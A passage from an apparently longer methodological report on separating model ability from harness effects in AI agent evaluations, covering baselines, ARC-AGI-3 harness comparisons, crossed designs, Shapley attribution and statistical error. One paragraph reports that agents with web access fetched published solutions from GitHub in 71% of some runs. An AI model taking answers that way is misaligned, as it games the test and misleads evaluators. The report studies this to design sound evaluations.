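Experimenters often leave out the condition with the harness but no model, although it takes almost no resources to run. At the wholesaler, a fixed script could replace the model, always looking up the purchase order, comparing it with the warehouse record and booking the lower quantity. If the script got 700 invoices right, the model would account for 240 of the full system's 940 successes. By comparison with the minimal harness, which gets 200 right, 740 of the successes depended on the harness. These figures total more than 940 because some invoices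 need both the model and the full harness. If the full system also gets right every invoice that the script or the minimal harness gets right, between 40 and 240 invoices need both.

A script tests whether the job needs a model at all, and a weak model tests whether it needs a good one. The weak model's result is harder to interpret, since the model may fail because it operates the harness poorly, not because the job is difficult.

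### What a new employee would get

People need tools too, so a fair baseline for many purposes is whatever a firm would give a competent new employee. On her first morning, the wholesaler's clerk got a login, a search screen for purchase orders, a sheet with the tax codes and a colleague to ask. If she had been given a command line and a raw database, with no tax codes, she might have booked very few invoices, but nobody would have concluded that clerks are useless without special tooling.

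This moves some items from the tailored harness into the baseline. The facts about the firm's tax codes belong in both conditions, since no worker could guess them. Similarly, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a test measures guesswork rather than capability if it leaves out a file path that the grading assumes. The purchase-order search is less obvious. If the accounting program already has a search screen for staff, the programmers only translated it into a form the model can use, so an equivalent belongs in the baseline. The PDF converter stays on the tailored side, because the clerk can read a PDF without it.

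This baseline can make dependence disappear by definition. The firm still had to pay somebody to translate the search screen, and a forecast of how fast agents will spread has to include that work. If the budget allows, it is better to test agents with both a minimal harness and one that has a new employee's equipment. The difference between the two results shows how much of the gap comes from things any worker would need.

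ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* likens the official condition to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, with no training, no briefing on strategy and no external tools. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them had completed. ARC Prize also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats those runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

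Equal equipment is hard to define, however, when comparing people with models. A person can remember what she was thinking a minute ago without a tool, but a model has access only to the earlier thinking that the harness puts back into its context. If the harness returns only brief notes, the model has less of its earlier thinking to work with than the person does.

### Who makes the decisions

Two harnesses with the same number of tools can leave very different amounts of work to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, a different group from the one that proposed the Harness Card, classify harnesses by who makes the decisions on which success depends. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, worked with ComtradeBench, an existing benchmark of data extraction. An agent has to fetch every page of a set of trade records from a mock service,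 remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit a clean set. The service sometimes fails on purpose, so the agent also has to cope with errors. It always has three tools, which describe the task, fetch a page and submit the result. The researchers varied the software around those tools:

- At L0, the harness retries after errors, removes duplicates and summary rows, goes through all the pages, and assembles and submits the result. The model only fills in details such as which query to run.
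- At L1, the harness handles the pages and writes the final file. The model decides whether to retry or skip when the service fails.
- At L2, the model does everything, including writing out the complete set of cleaned records.

L0 hid the differences between models because the harness led to nearly the same result whatever ran inside it. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, which used L0, Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test on the task with duplicate records, seven models from three providers submitted correct, byte-identical data.

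At L2, the same seven models had F1 scores spanning the whole range from 0 to 1, where missing or wrong records lower the score. Four models scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. But Llama had retrieved about 83% of the records at L1, and at L2 it submitted an empty set. It failed at copying out the records, which a few lines of code could have done, so its score of 0 is weak evidence of how it deals with a faulty service. The researchers excluded one task because it required the model to write out 750 rows, more than fit into a single submission.

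L1 was meant to separate the decision from the chore, but it contained no real decision, since the models never chose to skip in 120 runs. The share of records retrieved also stayed near 83% for every model because of how the mock service overwrote duplicates. Running more episodes would not have helped. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues recommend checking for this problem before the experiment with simple scripts that always retry or always skip. If the scripts score the same, the decision can't distinguish between models either.

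The rule they draw from this applies well beyond their benchmark. Write $D_{\text{claimed}}$ for the decisions that a score is supposed to measure and $D_{\text{model}}$ for those that the harness leaves to the model. The score says something about the model's ability only if

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}.$$

Otherwise, the experimenter can let the model make the missing decisions or relabel the score as the whole system's performance. If the wholesaler's software compared the delivery with the order, computed the €42 and left the model only to write a polite email, the finance director's 94% would mostly measure the software's performance.

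Results at L2 are still unreliable if the scoring is poor. ComtradeBench's original scorer checked only the form of a submission, so it gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. At L2, it gave Llama 0.523 for submissions that contained no correct records.

These results come from one artificial kind of task, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other tasks, but the difficulty with L2 probably will. A minimal harness should leave the decisions to the model without adding chores that no worker in the job would face. That is a good reason to include a command line and the ability to write files.

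### One harness for fourteen models

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, tested 14 models on up to 300 tasks each, from rescheduling meetings and reconciling customer records to answering questions about videos. They chose not to run the models in commercial harnesses such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, although many customers use them that way, because those products differ in their tools and in how they retry after errors. A score would therefore reflect the product's engineering as well as the model. The products also change between releases, so nobody could reproduce a result after an update.

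They wrote one harness for all the models instead. It has the features that the commercial ones share, and no prompt, rule or branch specific to one model. Its 11 general tools run commands, handle and search files, use the web, and process images and video. Each task adds tools for the services it involves, such as a mock email account or calendar.

The harness is therefore general-purpose, except that the systems the agent can reach depend on the task. This fits the new-employee standard, since a person asked to move a meeting would get access to the calendar. Because the harness supplies that access, the scores don't measure how well a model would do if it had to write the connection to the calendar itself.

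A common harness can still suit some models better than others, and this one resembles Claude Code, among other products. Ye and colleagues give two reasons to think that it does not favour Anthropic's models. No family of models led on every measure, and the harness rejected a smaller share of tool requests as malformed from several competitors than from Claude (1.1% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, and 2.1% from Claude Opus 4.6). The second reason suggests that the tool format does not favour Claude, but a model could make every request correctly and still plan worse than it does in its maker's product. Running a few of the models on the same tasks in both the common harness and their makers' products would test this more directly.

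Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models through the four general harnesses that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Changing the harness changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. With only 15 tasks for each combination of model and harness, none of the differences was statistically significant, but they were large enough that a ranking from one harness looks provisional.

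### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in its Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a handful of possible moves. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. If a typical successful human needs $h$ moves for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

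$$\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves does not lower the score. The scale is demanding, because OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the benchmark's public games.

Neither harness contains hints about the games. They differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps any notes the model writes in its visible replies, but drops the private reasoning it produces before each reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses "compaction", which condenses a conversation when it gets too long.

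The headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. Astra's best Standard result was at the "max" setting, and its best Provider Adapter result was at "high". ARC Prize published all the combinations, so it is possible to compare like with like:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
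| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effect of the harness is 36 or 80 points, depending on the reasoning setting, which is separate from the harness. Longer reasoning before each move seems to make up for part of the missing memory, though "none" scored higher than "low" in the Standard harness, which doesn't fit this explanation. ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation only once, so some of the irregularity may be noise. Scores in the Provider Adapter harness are also so close to the maximum that they leave little room to measure further improvement. This harness was cheaper at every setting, costing $17,332 at "max" compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

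ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison between models because every model gets the same interface. An adapter uses whatever its provider has built, so comparing Astra in OpenAI's adapter with a competitor's model in another adapter would also compare the two companies' engineering. ARC Prize also says that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

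Comparing scores from the two harnesses can be badly misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

OpenAI had made the case for the other harness in July, after Sol's low scores. When it enabled preserved reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that Sol had to work out the game again before every move in the official harness, because it could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved and runs them this way in ChatGPT and its coding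 product Codex. Businesses that rent the model can enable the same settings, so the official harness tests it under settings that few customers would choose. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra point in the same direction.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in official scores to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. The interface matters because even a neutral harness gives one model an advantage if that model keeps its reasoning between moves and another company's model loses it.

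The Standard harness is better for comparing models, as long as it lowers all their scores by about the same amount. The Provider Adapter harness is the better baseline for a firm that wants to know whether it will have to hire programmers, because it is tailored to a model but not to a task, and OpenAI built its main features once for all its customers. The 36-point difference is good evidence that Astra depends on memory software that suits it. It is almost no evidence of whether Astra depends on people who know the task, because neither harness included any knowledge of the games.

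### Models trained inside a harness

OpenAI's argument points to a more general problem. Developers train models as agents on tasks in a particular harness, and a model can learn that harness's conventions too. Testing the model in a plain harness then underestimates its ability, and part of the measured gap reflects only its unfamiliarity with the plain harness. El Filali and Bedar note that even changing the prompt format can make a model fail dramatically if its training used a different one.

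A richer harness can also make an unprepared model worse. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the language model Qwen attempted 100 visual puzzles that it had not seen before. Without special training, it solved 31 in a simple loop that kept nothing between calls and only 18 in a more elaborate harness. Written guidance from an expert raised its results in that harness from between 13 and 26 to between 22 and 33. After training in the harness, it solved between 47 and 52. The researchers conclude that Qwen had learned partly about the puzzles and partly how to operate the harness. Someone who tested only the untrained model would have found a negative harness gap and might have blamed the software's design.

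One remedy is to keep one harness out of training. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) first runs an untrained model through several harnesses on the same tasks to see how much its success depends on the interface. It then trains the model in three of them and tests it in a fourth. An improvement that carries over to the fourth harness is probably skill at the task, while one that disappears there was skill with particular software. This works if the fourth harness differs enough from the other three, since skill with the software would also carry over to a near copy of one of them.

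Developers can also reduce the problem by training models across many harnesses. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained this way did better in OpenClaw, which was not used in training, than models trained in only one harness. This held for both model sizes and all three benchmarks tested.

An evaluator usually can't retrain a commercial model and may not know which harness its maker used, but can make the plain harness less strange to the model by describing the tools clearly and allowing a few practice tasks that don't count. The evaluator can also check how many of the model's requests the harness rejects, as Ye and colleagues did, because a model that fails mostly through malformed requests hasn't really been tested on the job. It also helps to run the model in its maker's general harness. If it does much better there than in the plain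 one, and neither contains anything specific to the task, the difference is not evidence that the model needs tailored tooling.

### Harnesses tuned on known tasks

People who build a tailored harness usually look at the tasks as they work, so the harness may contain answers as well as tools. To demonstrate the extreme case, ARC Prize published a "harness" that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying the recorded moves of human players.

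In a less extreme case, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses, targeting three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without one of these harnesses, built at Duke, and 97.1% with it. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% both times. ARC Prize takes this as clear evidence that performance on seen games does not transfer to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three target games the paper names, so the results seem to support a slightly different conclusion, that a harness can transfer almost perfectly to one new task and not at all to another. The average score with the harness on these two games would be about 49%, which is far from either score, so results need to be available for each task.

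The usual protection is to hold some tasks back from anyone working on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for competitions. Claw-Eval also keeps a private set, and gives its public tasks version numbers. Tasks also need to be held back from agents that tune their own harnesses. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the gains were larger on the games that the models practised on than on held-out ones.

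Stored knowledge can also fail to transfer. In one arm of *Continual-ARC*, a second model, GLM, solved 98% of a stream of puzzles with expert guidance and left its programs and notes in the harness. These did not help Qwen on the held-out puzzles, although both sets of puzzles drew on the same library of 160 basic operations.

Comparing scores on known and held-out tasks works only if the two sets are equally hard. ARC Prize's own documents are inconsistent on this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but according to the testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. If a system scored 10 points higher on the public games, it would look overtuned if the policy is right and normal if the paper is right. It is safer to run the minimal harness on both sets as well and compare how far the tailored harness leads it on each.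 If the tailored harness leads by 30 points on the known tasks and by 12 on the held-out ones, 12 is the figure to report. Differences in difficulty will mostly cancel out, unless one set is so hard that both harnesses score near zero.

Which tasks to hold back depends on how far the claim is meant to reach. ARC Prize also objects to harnesses with strategies for ARC-AGI-3 in general, even if they work on unseen games, because it wants to measure general intelligence. The wholesaler has no such objection, because it paid the two programmers for strategies that handle supplier invoices. Its held-out set is next month's invoices, preferably including some from new suppliers. A vendor that wants to sell the harness to other wholesalers needs invoices from firms it has never worked with. Someone who claims that agents can spread to new trades without much preparation needs tasks from trades that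 the harness's builders never considered.

Guo and colleagues suggest designing harnesses in layers, with a general base and an adapter for each field, and they list replacing the adapter among useful tests. In the wholesaler's harness, the loop, logs and approval queue would stay, and a freight company's records and rules would replace the tax codes and purchase-order search. The agent's results with the new adapter would show how general the base is, and the hours spent writing the adapter would measure the work of adapting the harness to another trade.

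## Calculating the gap

After choosing the conditions, an experimenter runs the agent in each one and counts the successes. Suppose the wholesaler sets aside a batch of difficult invoices and gives them to its old model and to a new one, each in the minimal harness and in the tailored one. This is a *crossed design*, because every model runs in every harness. The results (invented, like the wholesaler) are:

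| | Minimal harness | Tailored harness | Harness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| New model | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| Model effect | 25 points | 20 points | |

Write $s(m,h)$ for the success rate of model $m$ in harness $h$, with 0 for the old model or the minimal harness and 1 for the new model or the tailored harness. The harness gap of a model is the difference along its row, and the model effect within a harness is the difference down its column:

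$$G_m = s(m,1) - s(m,0), \qquad M_h = s(1,h) - s(0,h).$$

The new model gains 5 points less from the tailored harness than the old one. This difference between the gaps is the *interaction*:

$$I = G_1 - G_0 = s(1,1) - s(1,0) - s(0,1) + s(0,0) = -5 \text{ points.}$$

Subtracting the model effects gives the same figure, 20 − 25 = −5.

A negative interaction means that the model and the harness partly replace each other. Perhaps the new model can work out the tax codes from last year's entries, so the programmers' two pages help it less. A positive interaction would mean that a better model gets more out of the same tools. The sign matters for forecasts because firms will eventually need little tailoring if the gap shrinks with each new model, and more if it grows. But two models are too few to establish a trend.

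### Which change comes first

The success rate rises by 50 points from the worst cell of the table to the best, and the finance director will want to know how many of those points come from the harness. The answer depends on which change the firm makes first. If it installs the tailored harness and then changes the model, the harness adds 30 points and the model adds 20. If it changes the model first, each adds 25. Both calculations use the same four measurements, but the −5 is subtracted from whichever change comes second.

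One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. This is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing what several players achieve together. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount the total rises when it joins, averaged over every possible order. As *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) notes, with only two factors this is just the average of the two orders. The harness gets (30 + 25)/2 = 27.5 points and the model gets (25 + 20)/2 = 22.5, which again add up to 50. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends the same method to banks that need to explain why this year's forecast differs from last year's, because the shares add up to the total difference and don't depend on an arbitrary order.

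The Shapley value is an average, so it can hide whether either change helps on its own. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with the new model and the tailored harness together, and on none with either change alone. The Shapley value is 30 points for each change. It would also be 30 points each if either change alone had brought the agent to 30%. A firm that can afford only one change would gain 30 points in the second case and nothing in the first.

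In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, Naszodi (2021) therefore prefers to report the interaction as a separate term. She compares it to the pleasure of drinking instant coffee, which can't sensibly be divided between the powder and the water because the drink needs both. Reported this way, the wholesaler's 50 points are 25 for the model, 30 for the harness and −5 for the interaction. How the interaction is treated can change a study's conclusion. In Naszodi's data on how often couples have the same level of education, the estimated effect of changing preferences in Romania between 1977 and 1992 switches from negative to positive if it includes the interaction.

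A firm making a particular decision needs neither method. If it already rents the new model and is deciding whether to pay the programmers, the relevant gap is the new model's 25 points, not the old model's 30. The Shapley value is more useful for a general statement about where past progress came from. Whichever figure a report puts first, it should include all four success rates so that readers can calculate the others. Sometimes the order hardly matters, as when Gundlach and colleagues added models and harnesses to a statistical model of leaderboard scores and got similar results in either order.

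The number of combinations grows quickly if the experimenter also divides the harness into parts. Five parts that are each on or off give 32 combinations, and there are 120 orders in which to add them. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations for one small model on one set of questions. Adding up the effects of the single parts predicted a left-out combination better than a formula that included interactions between pairs. If this held more widely, experimenters could test parts one at a time, but one model and one set of questions are weak evidence that it does.

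### Interactions and residuals

Some papers report a *residual* instead of the interaction, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, who are a different group from the two Zhang teams above, take each cell and subtract the model's average and the harness's average. They then add back the average of all cells, which they would otherwise have subtracted twice:

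$$\Delta_{m,h} = s(m,h) - \bar{s}(m,\cdot) - \bar{s}(\cdot,h) + \bar{s}(\cdot,\cdot).$$

They apply this to the share of runs that end normally with something to grade, rather than to the success rate, but the arithmetic is the same. At the wholesaler, the new model averages 57.5%, the tailored harness 60% and all four cells 46.25%. The residual for the new model in the tailored harness is 70 − 57.5 − 60 + 46.25 = −1.25 points, and the other three residuals are also 1.25 points in size. In a table of two models and two harnesses, the residual is always a quarter of the interaction, so anyone who mistakes 1.25 for the interaction will greatly underestimate how much the pairing matters.

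Larger tables have no fixed ratio, but combining four residuals in the same way as the four success rates gives the interaction for any two models and two harnesses. For example, *When Agents Fail* includes residuals for the models Kimi and MiniMax in the harnesses OpenCode and Codex CLI on 45 coding tasks. None of the four is larger than 18 points, but together they give an interaction of 31, meaning that moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode raised Kimi's rate of valid runs by 31 points more than MiniMax's.

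### How many runs are enough

The wholesaler's percentages would come out differently if it repeated the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this. A success rate $s$ from $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, and about 95% of the time the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. The interaction combines four such rates, and their squared errors add up. With 100 independent runs per cell, its standard error is

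$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.45 \cdot 0.55 + 0.7 \cdot 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.093,$$

or 9.3 points. The 95% interval is therefore −5 ± 18 points, from −23 to +13. After 400 runs, the wholesaler still doesn't know whether the new model needs the harness less than the old one or more.

The gaps are much clearer. The new model's gap is 25 ± 13 points, and the average of the two gaps is 27.5 ± 9. The experiment is large enough to show that the harness matters but far too small to show whether its importance is changing. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction, the wholesaler would need about 2,700 independent runs per cell, or nearly 11,000 in total.

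Using the same tasks in every cell makes the experiment more efficient. Some invoices are easier than others whatever the harness, so with separate batches one cell might get more of the easy ones by luck. Suppose the new model attempts the same 100 invoices in both harnesses. It books 40 correctly in both, 30 only in the tailored one, 5 only in the minimal one, and 25 in neither. The gap is still 25 points, but its margin falls from 13 points to about 10.5, because only the 35 invoices with different outcomes contribute to the uncertainty. The same approach works for the interaction, which is the average of $s(1,1) - s(1,0) - s(0,1) + s(0,0)$ computed for each invoice.

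An agent can also succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The score of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. According to their power analysis, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting an improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 36.

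Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the likeliest next word each time, did not make the agents repeatable for Bjarnason and colleagues, who still found standard deviations above 1.5 points. Miller also advises against it, because it changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the variation between tasks.

Repeating runs removes only part of the uncertainty. If each of $n$ tasks gets $K$ attempts, the variance of the average score is

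$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is a task's own success rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt at it. More attempts shrink only the second term. Miller works out the case where tasks are spread evenly from impossible to certain. Four attempts per task then halve the variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. So 100 invoices with four attempts each are worth about as much as 200 invoices with one attempt, although they cost as much as 400. It is usually better to add invoices first and repeat them when there are no more to be had.

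Counting those 400 attempts as 400 independent results would make the intervals too narrow. *Resampling by task* avoids this. A computer draws 100 invoices at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every attempt in every cell for each invoice drawn, then recalculates the gaps and the interaction from the full set of 100. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *When Agents Fail* uses 2,000 draws with four attempts per task. If tasks come in groups, the computer has to draw whole groups. For example, the wholesaler's invoices from one supplier share a layout, so an agent that misreads one will probably misread them all. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the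 questions as independent.

The simplest safeguard is to rerun the same agent with nothing changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the differences between three coding harnesses with the differences between such reruns. With one model, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, one fell 3.4 points behind another, which was statistically significant on its own, but no difference was significant once they combined both runs. In small test sets, chance can hide much larger effects. At the rate of disagreement they observed, a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. The largest effect in the customer-service test by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues amounts to only four tasks.

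All of these intervals apply only to the harnesses in the experiment. The wholesaler's tailored harness is one product of two particular programmers, and no number of invoices can show what another pair would have built. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express this as a ceiling. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance between models that persists across harnesses and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance that belongs to particular pairings. With $n_a$ harnesses and unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is at most

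$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}.$$

If the variance from model-harness pairings is half the variance between models, reliability cannot exceed 0.8 with two harnesses or 0.89 with four, however many tasks there are. On the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues analysed, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. More tasks also cannot make up for too few harnesses when testing a claim about tailored harnesses in general, so the test needs several of them, preferably from different builders.

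### Equal conditions, and what they cost

A harness that makes three attempts at each invoice and keeps the best will look better than one that makes a single attempt, even if its tools are useless. The cells therefore need the same budget, time limit and permissions, each of which is harder to equalise than it sounds.

Budgets are often set in tokens, but a comparison under an equal token limit would partly measure how long each harness's instructions are. In the experiment by Liu and Han, Claude Code sent 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions to the model at every step, and mini-SWE-agent sent 800. After 50 steps, that comes to 830,000 tokens for Claude Code and 40,000 for mini-SWE-agent. A limit of a million tokens would leave Claude Code few tokens for the task. However, most of the 830,000 are repeats, which providers sell at a discount. One vendor charged 29% of the full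 price for repeated input, and another charged only 3%.

*Escher-Loop* (2026) partly fixes this by counting each input token as a quarter of an output token, which matches the prices paid in the study, but its formula doesn't account for repeats. A spending limit, calculated from one fixed price list for each model, accounts for both repeats and the difference in token prices. It also suits firms because they pay in money.

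Equal limits don't guarantee equal spending. The minimal harness may spend only €0.10 of a €1 limit. The experimenter can let it retry until the money runs out, but then needs a rule for choosing among the attempts without looking at the correct answers. Even with a matched budget, a small test may not settle what caused a gain. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared a single agent with designs that divide decisions about value-added tax among several agents. The best of these got 83% right, compared with 76.5% for the single agent, which had a longer prompt to use up the extra budget. With only 40 cases, the researchers could not rule out that the budget explained the advantage, so they reported the result as inconclusive, as their preset rules required.

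Time limits matter most when one harness is slower. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons, OpenCode had 96 minutes per task and Claude Code had ten hours. Nine OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and six of those failed. Only a rerun with the longer limit could show whether this had distorted the comparison. The rerun eliminated the timeouts but changed the number of successes by only one, so the unequal limits had little effect on the comparison.

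Differences in permissions can distort the gap much more. When Liu and Han's agents had web access in early tests, 71% of the runs with the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network for every harness. If only one harness had included a web tool, the gap would have measured access to the answers. At the wholesaler, neither harness should be able to see how the clerk booked the test invoices.

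Even when every limit is equal, the experimenter should report the cost alongside each score. On the 45 hardest coding tasks, each run twice with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36. The cost per success was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code's five additional successes therefore cost about 25 yuan each, and a difference of five was small enough to be chance. Token counts alone would not be enough, because *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that tokens and dollars were related to accuracy in different ways, partly because one of its harnesses never used the discount for repeated input. Where the budget allows, the experimenter can measure success at several spending limits and plot the results, as Gundlach and colleagues did with leaderboard data. The gap may change with the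 limit, for example from 25 points at €0.20 per invoice to 10 points at €2.

### Success rates near 0% and 100%

Scores have less room to differ near 0% and 100%, which distorts a gap measured in percentage points. If the minimal harness has no connection to the accounting system, both models score 0% in it, and the model effect there is zero however much they differ. If the old model scores 50% and the new one 70% in the tailored harness, the interaction is +20 points. This happens because the minimal harness can't show any difference between the models, but the new model seems to get much more out of the tailored tools. Near the top, a model that already gets 96% right can gain at most 4 points, so its small gap may look like independence from the harness.

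The usual remedy is to convert each success rate $s$ to a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\mathrm{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

On the logit scale, an increase from 50% to 60% is 0.41, and one from 90% to 95% is 0.75, because the odds rise from 9 to 19. The first increase is twice as large as the second in percentage points but only slightly more than half as large in logits. Gundlach and colleagues use logits for this reason, arguing that a percentage point near the top of the range often represents a larger gain in ability than one near the middle.

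On the logit scale, the wholesaler's harness gap is 1.39 for the old model and 1.05 for the new one. The interaction is −0.34, with an interval of about ±0.86, so its sign is as uncertain as before. The two scales agree in this example, but they may not when rates are closer to 0% or 100%, and a report should then give both. The logit scale is probably better for measuring how much a harness adds to an agent's ability, while percentage points are more useful for measuring the clerk's workload, because 5 points of 1,000 invoices are 50 invoices whatever the starting rate.

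The logit of 0% or 100% is infinite, so logits fail where the problem is worst. Hardy and colleagues avoid this by fitting a model to the individual successes and failures instead of to rates. The result for a rate of 0% or 100% then depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so it is better to use harder or easier tasks if there are any. The simple formula for the standard error also fails at these extremes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in one of the harnesses that Nadgir and colleagues tested, and the formula would give an error of zero. They used Wilson's method, which gives an interval from 91% to 100%, so the agent's true failure rate could still be one in twelve.

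### Reading failures when there is only one harness

Sometimes a comparison isn't possible, for example because a vendor sells its agent in only one harness or because the experiment is over and only the logs remain. A reviewer can then read the failed runs and judge, for each one, whether the model had what it needed and still made a mistake, whether a general improvement such as a longer time limit would have prevented the failure, or whether only a change made for that task would have helped. Suppose an agent gets 45 invoices out of 100 right, and the reviewer attributes 30 of the 55 failures to general faults in the harness and 5 to task-specific ones. A better general harness might then have reached 75% and a tailored one 80%, with the remaining 20 failures attributed to the model.

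Nadgir and colleagues have data that can test such judgements, because they also ran the same models in other harnesses. Their 39 tasks ask an agent to reproduce a result from a published study using its code. With the help of a language model, they sorted 56 failures by cause:

- 18 wrong calculations, or calculations of the wrong quantity
- 17 timeouts, of which 14 followed a series of failed repairs
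- 7 runs in which the agent gave up
- 6 failures to install the necessary software
- 8 others, such as rounding errors or misread charts

Of the 18 wrong calculations, 14 came from one harness, CORE-Agent, though most readers would blame the model for a wrong calculation and the harness for an installation problem. Two of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each solved every task in at least one harness, so all of their failures, whatever the label, were on tasks that the model could do.

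Several attempts at a task are more likely to produce a success than one, even with the same harness, so a harness may not have caused every failure that another harness avoids. In *ReCreate* (2026), five harnesses using the same model together solved 184 programming issues, while the best of them solved 147. The paper treats the other 37 as failures that a better harness could fix, but the best harness would probably have solved some of them if it had tried again. In *When Agents Fail*, one unchanged pairing of model and harness solved 82% of its coding tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with an average of 63% per attempt.

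A fault can also be obvious in the logs but explain little of a low score. On a set of office tasks, Kimi scored 11.9 out of 100 in the harness Pi CLI and 70.4 in OpenCode. In 40.5% of the Pi attempts, the model's reasoning included an action it was about to take, but the model then neither took the action nor wrote anything. Attempts with this fault scored less than 1.3 points below those without it, so something else must have lowered the scores of both groups.

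A rerun with the fix in place is much stronger evidence than a judgement that the fix would work, because an agent that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next, and a fix can break runs that used to succeed. Liu and Han did such a rerun for OpenCode runs that had ended because a response reached its length limit. With one Qwen model, 33 of 34 such runs had failed, but raising the limit helped less than that failure rate might suggest. They took 73 tasks on which a run had ended this way and ran each twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which was not statistically significant. Since 59% of the attempts succeeded even with the old limit, many of the original failures must have been partly bad luck.

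If a vendor allows even small changes to its harness, a sample of the failures is worth testing this way. Of the 30 invoices that the reader considered fixable, the wholesaler might rerun 20 with the fix and the same 20 without it. If 12 succeed with the fix and 5 without it, the fix accounts for 7 successes in 20. That is about 10 of the 30, before subtracting any invoices that the agent used to book correctly and now gets wrong.

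## What controlled comparisons have found

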